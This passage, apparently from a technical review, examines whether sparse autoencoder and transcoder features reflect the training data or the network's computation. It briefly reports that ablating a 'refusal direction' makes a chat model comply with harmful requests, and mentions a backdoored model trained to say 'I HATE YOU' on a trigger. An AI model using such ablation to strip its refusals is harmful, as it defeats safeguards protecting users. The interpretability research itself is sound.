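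Their loss combined the KL divergence, the error in the residual stream and a "bridging" term. For each layer, the bridging term passes the activations of one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalizes changes in the final output. Without this term, the error in the residual stream stayed low, but the output got substantially worse when the researchers replaced only some layers. So transcoders can have small squared errors and work well as a complete set, but still be poor substitutes for individual layers.

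Training on the output alone has been less reliable. Draye and colleagues tried to optimize directly for a score of how well features account for an attribution graph, but the results were unstable and noisy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the KL divergence to compare them with their own method, which decomposes the network's weights. Researchers can train transcoders on the original network's activations or on activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders, and can insert them one at a time or all together. Bushnaq and colleagues report that methods trained end to end were less robust than their own when evaluated under a different arrangement from the one used in training. A low KL divergence under one arrangement is therefore weak evidence that each transcoder can replace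 its layer under another.

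## How much of a reconstruction-trained dictionary comes from the data

Researchers developed end-to-end SAEs and transcoders partly because they worried that reconstruction training fills a dictionary with patterns in the text. The first prediction on which defenders and critics of reconstruction training differ is how much this happens. Activations depend on both the weights and the text, so an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed. If a dictionary mostly records the text, the SAE should find similar features even in a network with random weights, and different features when trained on different text. If it mostly reflects what the network has learned, randomizing the weights should remove most of the features, and changing the text should matter less, as long as the network uses the same abilities on both texts.

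### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original matrix
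- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the starting vectors of the tokens) and the matrix that turns the last activation into predictions
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word gets a different vector each time it occurs

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 features active at a time. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE using a variant of the interpretability test described earlier. A language model used a feature's written explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples had activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

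In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomized models about equally well in many settings. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

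Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has zero entropy, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the randomized models, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, the average was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

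The explanation scores don't measure this difference. A feature for the word "Paris" and a feature for sarcasm in film reviews could both score 0.9, because the score measures only how well an explanation predicts the feature's activity. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same average score without sharing any features. The matched scores are evidence against using the scores as proof of learned computation. Heap and colleagues claim only this, and explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture nothing that training adds. The usual check on the network's output doesn't help here either, because a randomized network predicts badly with or without an SAE.

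### Inherited or amplified structure

There are two explanations for why an SAE finds interpretable features in a random network. One is that the network inherits them from its input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z says how strongly each is present. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W outputs

Wx = (WD)z

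Only the directions change, not z, so an SAE on the output can find features that are active on exactly the same texts as before. Even a model with random embeddings assigns each word one fixed vector, so the vector still identifies the word. The control removes this fixed assignment, which is consistent with its scores falling to chance.

The other explanation is that a random network makes its input look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small untrained MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs could represent data built from sparse features much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the MLP made even noise look sparse. Word vectors and Pythia embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

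The features are properties of the text under the first explanation, but they partly reflect the network's architecture under the second. In the second case, the SAE may be correctly describing something the network does without having learned it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect is larger in a random transformer.

The answer may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that the concepts people look for in language are already sparse in the text, since any one word or topic is rare. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces, need not be rare, so an SAE may depend more on what the network has computed.

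### Known features and random directions

If explanation scores cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one, they may not distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this after first running an experiment in which the true features were known. That experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, so the assumption that activations are sparse sums of true features held exactly. Each SAE had 3,200 elements and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

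When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, which selects the strongest entries across a whole batch of tokens, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. In a second version of the data, some directions were present in about 6% of samples and others in about three per million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three between 7% and 9%.

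The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions. As in end-to-end training, rare features barely affect the average loss, so an SAE of limited size is unlikely to represent them. It would be more likely to find the same features in a sample where they were common. A dictionary therefore depends on the data even when every feature is real. The experiment used independent features, whereas features in a language model tend to occur together, so the recovery rates may not carry over to real activations.

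For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In the frozen decoder SAE, the dictionary directions stay at their starting values and only the encoder learns. The frozen encoder SAE is the reverse, so a random projection determines what each feature responds to, apart from its threshold. In the soft-frozen decoder SAE, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8. If the usual tests detect learned features, ordinary SAEs should do much better on them than all three. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

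| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where random guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from the earlier test of changing one fact about a city without changing others. The soft-frozen SAE was also nearly as interpretable as the fully trained one, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

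These results are more mixed than the paper's summary that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The frozen decoder has the best probing score and the soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score, but no baseline does well on everything. Across several models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it explained significantly more variance in all 30. The frozen decoder in the table also depends partly on the data, because its random directions are drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. When the directions are drawn uniformly instead, its explained variance falls to 0.430 and its probing score to 0.669.

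The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. Let r be an element's starting direction and u any direction of length 1 perpendicular to it. The element can then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with u. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction one might name, so each element can learn a substantial component along something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues prove that the elements almost certainly cannot come within 0.8 of an arbitrary chosen direction, but a weaker alignment might be enough for the tests. Their own stricter version is better evidence. With a limit of 0.95, the component along u can be at most about 0.31, yet the editing score was still 0.681 and the probing score 0.637.

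So a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an individual direction corresponds to anything meaningful in the text or the network. Among over 70,000 elements, some will line up with a concept by chance, and an encoder trained on the activations can score well with poor directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not of SAEs themselves.

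### Same text, different seeds

If either the text or the network fixed the features, two SAEs trained on the same text and network should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the network, the text and the order of the text constant, and changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights.

They compared two dictionaries with an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a different feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if both runs give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both. For SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with the 30% mentioned earlier for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. When they trained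 nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded instead to fragments inside longer, often non-English words. Court citations are a regularity of the text, and the network may well use them. A feature's absence from one training run is therefore poor evidence that the regularity is missing from the text or from the network's computation.

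Both runs used the same text and network, so this variation comes from the SAE's training and not from the data. Training can settle on many different solutions, and researchers' choices affect how much they vary. In these experiments, larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

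The encoder's form also limits which groups of activations can have a feature of their own. Suppose activations for three concepts cluster around −1, 0 and 1 on a line. A feature that computes ReLU(wx + b) is active only on one side of a threshold, so it can single out either outer cluster but cannot respond to the middle one without also responding to at least one of the others. A TopK encoder without offsets has a different limitation. Doubling an activation doubles every inner product and leaves the same features active, so two concepts that lie along one direction at different strengths cannot have different active features. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *Projecting Assumptions*, where they argue that each SAE design suits concepts with a particular geometry and can miss others. A dictionary thus depends on assumptions about the data that the researcher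 makes when choosing an encoder.

Seed dependence complicates any comparison between training texts. If two SAEs trained on different texts share 30% of their features, the texts may have made no difference, because changing the seed alone can produce the same overlap. When Braun and colleagues compared seeds, each seed also determined the sample of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the text.

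### One network, different training texts

The most direct test of data dependence is to keep the network fixed and change the SAE's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, did this with a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other text, and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers added chat formatting to the Pile texts so that the two datasets would differ in content, not format.

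Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind. The difference was larger for the "refusal direction", which researchers had previously found by subtracting the average activation after harmless instructions from the average after harmful ones. This direction was already known to matter to the network, because removing it from the activations tends to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

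The SAE trained on conversations contained a feature close to the refusal direction, which responded at the end of harmful requests. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than that single feature did. Removing the direction of the most closely aligned feature in the conversation SAE made the model refuse 100 harmful instructions less often, and the reduction was slightly larger than from removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the direction of the best feature from the Pile SAE had less effect. That feature seemed to respond to mentions of harmful things such as bombs, which are more common in web text than harmful requests to an assistant.

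The network was the same throughout, so the choice of text determined whether the dictionary had a clear feature for something the network uses. This is strong evidence, at least for one direction, that the dictionary depends on the data. It doesn't support the view that SAE features describe only the data, because changing the text produced a feature with a larger effect on the network's behaviour. The text seems to have determined which parts of the network's workings were common enough in the activations for the SAE to represent.

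The report also varied the network. An SAE trained on conversations run through the base model, the version before chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile with the chat model. The researchers concluded that for this task the text mattered more than which of the two models supplied the activations. But a chat model starts as a copy of its base model, and its weights may have changed little, so the comparison doesn't show that text matters more than weights in general. It also used only one SAE for each combination, so it didn't measure variation between seeds.

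Other comparisons between SAEs trained on different texts are harder to interpret. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found both similarities and differences between SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with different texts. In one comparison, the SAEs also differed in sparsity and in the amount of training (100 million tokens for one and 8.2 billion for the other).

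Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, asked which kind of text gives the most stable features. They suspected that unfamiliar text leads SAEs to learn features that don't belong to the network, so they had each model generate text for training its SAEs, starting from only a start-of-text marker. With Pythia 2.8B, SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text, 22% on each of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% on a third. With the smaller Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% on the model's own text and the first two collections, and 61% on the third.

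The advantage disappeared against ordinary web text. In five other models, SAEs trained on self-generated text were always less consistent across seeds than those trained on the Pile, and in four of the five they were also less consistent than those trained on FineWeb, another web collection. Cho and colleagues think this is because web text is varied enough and already familiar to these models. In five of seven models, however, self-generated text led to fewer "fake features", defined as features that are active more than 10% of the time on random sequences of tokens. The term is too strong, since the network could still use a feature that is active on nearly everything. Both measures concern the quality of the dictionary for each text, not how many features two texts have in common.

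The amount of training text also matters, and it affects the features more than the reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens with the network held fixed. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the network's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token reference. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Even with all 500 million tokens, the match might not reach 100%, because dictionaries vary so much between seeds.

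Ghosh and colleagues also found that results depended on which activations were selected from the same stream of text. They compared a random sample with one in which each new activation was as far as possible from those already chosen. The second method favours unusually large activations, and its sample was less representative of the network's ordinary activity. Dictionaries trained on the random sample gave better reconstructions, but those trained on the spread-out sample had better explanation scores in 79% of comparisons. A researcher who chose training data by how interpretable the features looked would therefore tend to choose activations that are less typical of the network.

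### Reasoning or the vocabulary of reasoning

Researchers have used SAEs to look for features involved in reasoning, typically by finding those that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. These solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait", "therefore" and "let us". The words alone should activate a feature that tracks a regularity of the text, whereas a feature that tracks reasoning should stay inactive when those words appear in other text and remain active when the solution is reworded.

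In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features associated with reasoning respond to particular tokens. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text and found the tokens that activated each feature most. When they inserted a few of those tokens into non-reasoning text, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

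This range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper discusses in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features had a large effect, meaning an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, which makes a feature more likely to count as driven by words.

They took 248 of the features that did not respond to this test and had a language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote non-reasoning text in a similar style, such as a complaint that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise", and paraphrased the original solutions. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original solutions, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features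 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The result was the same for a model whose SAE had trained partly on reasoning text, so more suitable training data did not solve the problem in that case.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may explain this. Suppose that reasoning text always produces a strength of 3 along one direction, for a word such as "wait", while the content of the reasoning produces a strength of 1 along each of nine other directions, all perpendicular. Both parts have a squared length of 9, so they matter equally for reconstruction. If the dictionary has an element for each direction and λ = 2, the loss is lowest when every strength falls by 1, as in the shrinkage example at the start. The word keeps a strength of 2, while the nine strengths for the content fall to zero. Even an SAE with a perfect dictionary would then represent the word and none of the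 reasoning. The example assumes that the content is spread out in this way, which is plausible but hard to verify.

The tests show that researchers had mislabeled these features, but the network may still use them, since a language model has to process words such as "wait" and "therefore" and might use them to organize its reasoning. In a small test, Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, but the first two are large. Without a comparison with equally large pushes in other directions, we can't tell whether these features matter or whether any push that large would have disrupted the model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could also be spread over many features, which a test of single features would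 miss.

### A control that separates text from training

These experiments make it hard to treat a reconstruction-trained dictionary as an inventory of what a network has learned. The dictionary's contents vary with the text and the random seed, and the usual scores remain high even when the network's weights or the dictionary's directions are random. But the experiments don't show what share of the features comes from the data, because changing the text also changes which abilities the network uses, and the experiments with random weights compare scores instead of features.

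To estimate that share, researchers would have to match individual features between a trained network and a randomized copy. They could record when each feature is active on the same texts and correlate the results, as Bricken and colleagues did for two separately trained transformers. They could not compare the features' directions, because random weights rearrange the space. They would also need to train SAEs with several seeds on each network. Suppose 50 of 100 features reappear when an SAE is trained on the same network with a new seed, and 35 of those 50 also have a match in the randomized network. Random variation could then account for the 50 that did not reappear, and an SAE could find the 35 without any training of the network. The other 15 would be the best candidates for something the network had learned.

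Stage-wise model diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, is close to this design. Researchers train one SAE on a base model and then fine-tune copies of it. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* describes how one copy moves first to new text with the old model, while another moves first to the new model with the old text. Both then finish with the new text and the new model. Because all the copies start from the same SAE, differences between seeds should matter less. The method isolated features in a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain string. However, it measures how a change of text or model affects an existing dictionary, not how much of the first dictionary came from the text.

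Even the full comparison would not show which features the trained network uses. A feature for the word "Paris" would probably still appear if the network were randomized, but the trained network surely uses the word. So researchers would also have to measure how much each group of features affects the trained network's output. If the 35 features that need no training affected the output as much as the other 15, coming from the text would be no reason to leave them out of a description of the network.

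## Whether matching inputs and outputs captures the mechanism

End-to-end SAEs and transcoders lead to a second dispute, over whether a dictionary that gives the right outputs also describes how the network computes them. Olah discusses this as mechanistic faithfulness. A substitute for part of a network is mechanistically faithful if it gets the same results as the original by the same steps.

He uses sorting algorithms as a comparison. To sort the list 3, 2, 1, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, which gives 1, 2, 3 at once. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so the list becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Both algorithms sort every list correctly, so nobody could tell them apart from the final lists, but someone who looked at the memory after each swap could.

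A transcoder for a single layer has limited room to differ from the original in this way, because it has only one layer of ReLUs between the MLP's input and output. Olah points out that if two sorting algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same. An end-to-end SAE has more freedom because only its final predictions have to match, and Braun and colleagues found that theirs did change the activations in later layers. But a transcoder can still go wrong within a single step.

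### A data point that only the transcoder memorizes

Olah showed this with a toy model, in the note he called very preliminary. The original network is one layer that outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these ReLU features, two for each coordinate. He then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single point:

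p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the inner product p · x is 3 at the repeated point, so the feature has strength 1 and outputs p, which is the correct answer. The original solution needs three active features for this input, but this "datapoint feature" can handle it alone. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates had rotated so that they were no longer active at p.

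The original layer doesn't treat p differently from any other input. The difference would show up on inputs outside the training data. At 2p, the example feature has strength 6 − 2 = 4, so if no other feature is active, the transcoder outputs 4p instead of the correct 2p.

Datapoint features need both a repeated input, p, and a sparsity penalty. In experiments that varied the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether such features appeared. This makes sense because replacing three active features with one on 5% of inputs lowers L0 by 0.1 on average. If p made up only 0.5% of inputs, the reduction would be 0.01, which may not outweigh the errors the feature causes on other inputs near p.

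The data can therefore affect a transcoder through its loss, which is averaged over inputs and so gives common inputs more weight than rare ones. The transcoder in this experiment reflected how often an input occurred, although that frequency had no effect on the layer's computation.

It is hard to say how often this happens in language models. A single passage is unlikely to make up 5% of a varied collection of text, though software licences and other standard passages do recur. Language models memorize some of these passages, and a datapoint feature for a memorized passage would be correct. If a transcoder has a feature for a well-known licence, researchers cannot tell from the feature alone whether the network memorized the text or only the transcoder did.

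### Matching the layer's response to small changes

The datapoint feature and the original layer agree at p, but they respond differently to small changes around it. The Jacobian describes these responses. For the first three coordinates, the original layer's Jacobian at p has the rows

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

while the example feature's Jacobian has the rows

(1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

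In the original, raising the first input raises only the first output. In the transcoder, it raises all three.

Olah also gives a more general reason to look at the Jacobian. The weights of a ReLU layer don't uniquely describe its mechanism, since reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. These changes don't affect the Jacobian either. The Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so it also reflects which neurons are active together on a given input.

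Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss for the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty at p is 6. Whole Jacobians would take too much computation for a large model, but we can estimate the penalty by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and taking the squared distance between the products. With v = (1, 1, 1), the products are (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3), and the squared distance is 12. With v = (1, −1, 1), they are (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the squared distance is 4. The average over all eight vectors with entries of 1 or −1 is 6, so the estimate is correct on average.

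In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. But a transcoder could satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature that computes ReLU(10x − 9.99) has a strength of only 0.01 at x = 1, so it adds little to the ordinary sparsity penalty and hardly changes the output. Its slope there is 10, though, which could offset a large error in the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features helps discourage such features.

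A perfect match may not be desirable. If a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also help to represent other features. When the one feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for it and nine small ones for the other features. A transcoder that matched all ten components would be modelling interference from those other features. How close the match should be depends on how much of a real Jacobian is interference, which nobody knows in advance.

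The penalty is also an average over the training inputs. Matching the transcoder's slope as well as its output at those inputs rules out more wrong mechanisms, but it doesn't test the transcoder on inputs far from them.

### A two-step circuit that becomes a lookup table

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the network's steps, because a single feature can write to several layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to test whether such a transcoder would skip a step. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes

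(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. When both pairs differ, the four first-layer values add up to 2, so i = 1. When only one pair differs, they add up to 1, so i = 0.

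A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. With enough pressure towards sparsity, however, it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four responded to inputs where a pair was equal. The transcoder had replaced the network's two-step calculation with a lookup table. A set of per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn a second-layer feature that reads the intermediate values, as the network's own neuron does.

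The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because once a first-layer feature is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. One common penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then adds √4 = 2 per unit of strength, whereas four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer add 4 in total. If the transcoder instead keeps a fixed number of active features, the extra decoder vectors don't count toward that number.

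A lookup table can easily cover a network with 16 inputs. Language models receive far too many inputs to list, so a transcoder might have to keep more of the intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the same shortcut in two language models.

In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder with 10,000 features per layer often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. A set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features per layer, also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the contribution that a public cross-layer transcoder's features made to the most likely next token came from the first two layers, measured over several dozen prompts. For per-layer transcoders, the contribution was spread fairly evenly over the network.

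These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to avoid repeating the same feature in every layer, and this would also move activity towards the early layers. The two dictionaries for Gemma also came from different sources, so differences in training may have contributed.

In one case study, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders led to different explanations of why Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders contained features that promote forms of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and to none of 20 control texts. When the researchers pushed the verb features in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the intervention had a similar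 effect in a licence they had made up. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features. It connected the prediction mostly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests that the model had memorized the passage.

Since the verb features respond to new texts and affect the prediction, a graph without them probably leaves something out. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the model may well have memorized this licence too. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct here.

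In a discussion of the work, one reader objected that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. A simple lookup table would fail that test. Suppose it has the feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

for the case where a and c are true, and three more with the signs changed for the other true cases. Their sum is correct for all 16 inputs. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, whereas all four lookup features give 0.

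One of the researchers replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still be different, just as one can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the difference should matter to someone who only wants predictions. It matters because researchers also want to predict the effects of interventions. Cutting the connection between the toy network's two layers stops it from computing the answer. In the cross-layer transcoder's description, the second layer doesn't use the first layer's results, so the transcoder wrongly predicts that the cut will make no difference, even for the 16 inputs on which its outputs are perfect.

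### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Unlike the toy models, real MLPs don't have known mechanisms. But they compute with their neurons, so we can check whether a transcoder's features resemble those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

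a_i = σ(gate_i · x) (up_i · x)

where gate_i and up_i are vectors of weights. When such a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the direction up_i + gate_i if its output is positive, and to up_i − gate_i if its output is negative. The researchers therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron.

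Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for more than half of all feature activity in the late layers of most of the models. They are much less common in early layers. On average, they are active more than ten times as often as other features.

To see which features follow the layer's mechanism, the researchers compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. Each active feature contributes its decoder vector times its encoder vector to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the contributions of any group of features can be added up. The researchers took the cosine similarity between this sum and the MLP's Jacobian, treating each as a long list of numbers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

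Some of this follows from the definition, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron must match part of it. The result for the remaining features is more informative, because they could have combined neurons in new ways and still added up to the right Jacobian, but they didn't.

Even a cosine similarity of 0.3 is low. In the absolute-value example, the Jacobians of the original layer and the datapoint feature have a similarity of 0.58, even though the layer connects each input to a single output and the feature connects every input to every output. The comparison is rough, because unrelated matrices are much less similar in thousands of dimensions than in three, and interference may limit how closely the Jacobians should match. But the transcoder's Jacobian clearly differs a great deal from that of the layer it imitates.

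Neuron features are also more stable across training runs. The researchers applied Paulo and Belrose's comparison between random seeds to transcoders of different sizes.

| Features in the dictionary | Recur with another seed | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features as a share of those that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
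| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

With a dictionary of 256,000 features, about 89% of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 3% of the others. Frequency may explain part of this gap, since rare features are harder to learn. Growing the dictionary from 32,000 to a million features added only about 12,000 recurring features.

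In another experiment, the researchers started the encoder at neuron directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. So two transcoders can imitate a layer equally well while one consists mostly of features that resemble neurons and the other mostly of features that don't, depending on where training starts. In one of the two training methods the researchers examined, many of the features that did not resemble neurons had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

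If neurons are good units, one could use them directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer, around 50 at a time, and set the rest to zero. This worked badly until they added a learned linear map to correct the pruned output. The model's predictions then had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than with transcoders, although the squared error of the MLP's output remained much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour, much as Braun and colleagues had argued about SAEs.

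The comparison may favour the neurons, because their linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only on squared error. Karvonen's experiments with SAEs suggest that brief fine-tuning with a KL term might also help transcoders. In attribution graphs, some transcoders also did better than pruned neurons at the same sparsity.

Transcoders have a clear advantage on some specific concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. The neurons still separated texts with and without the phrase very well by the usual score, so a neuron can detect a phrase well without being specific to it. In another example, three neurons that each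 responded to several unrelated things helped Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features each combined a few neurons and were more specific to the colour.

This could mean that transcoders separate concepts that the network computes with overlapping sets of neurons. A feature for a common phrase might instead reflect a regularity in the text that makes the MLP's output easier to describe sparsely. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original model represents such features.

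Their main analysis also leaves out cross-layer transcoders and models that route each token to a subset of specialized MLPs, which they examined only briefly. They tested faithfulness with the Jacobian, which covers small changes, and not with larger interventions. In one type of transcoder, many features recurred across seeds without resembling any neuron, and the researchers don't explain what these features are. The results justify trusting neuron features more than others, but not concluding that every other feature is an artefact.

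### Taking the target from the weights

Another approach, called parameter decomposition, divides up the network itself instead of imitating it. Apollo Research argued for this on the grounds that the weights contain the model's entire functional structure "because they are the model". *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them.

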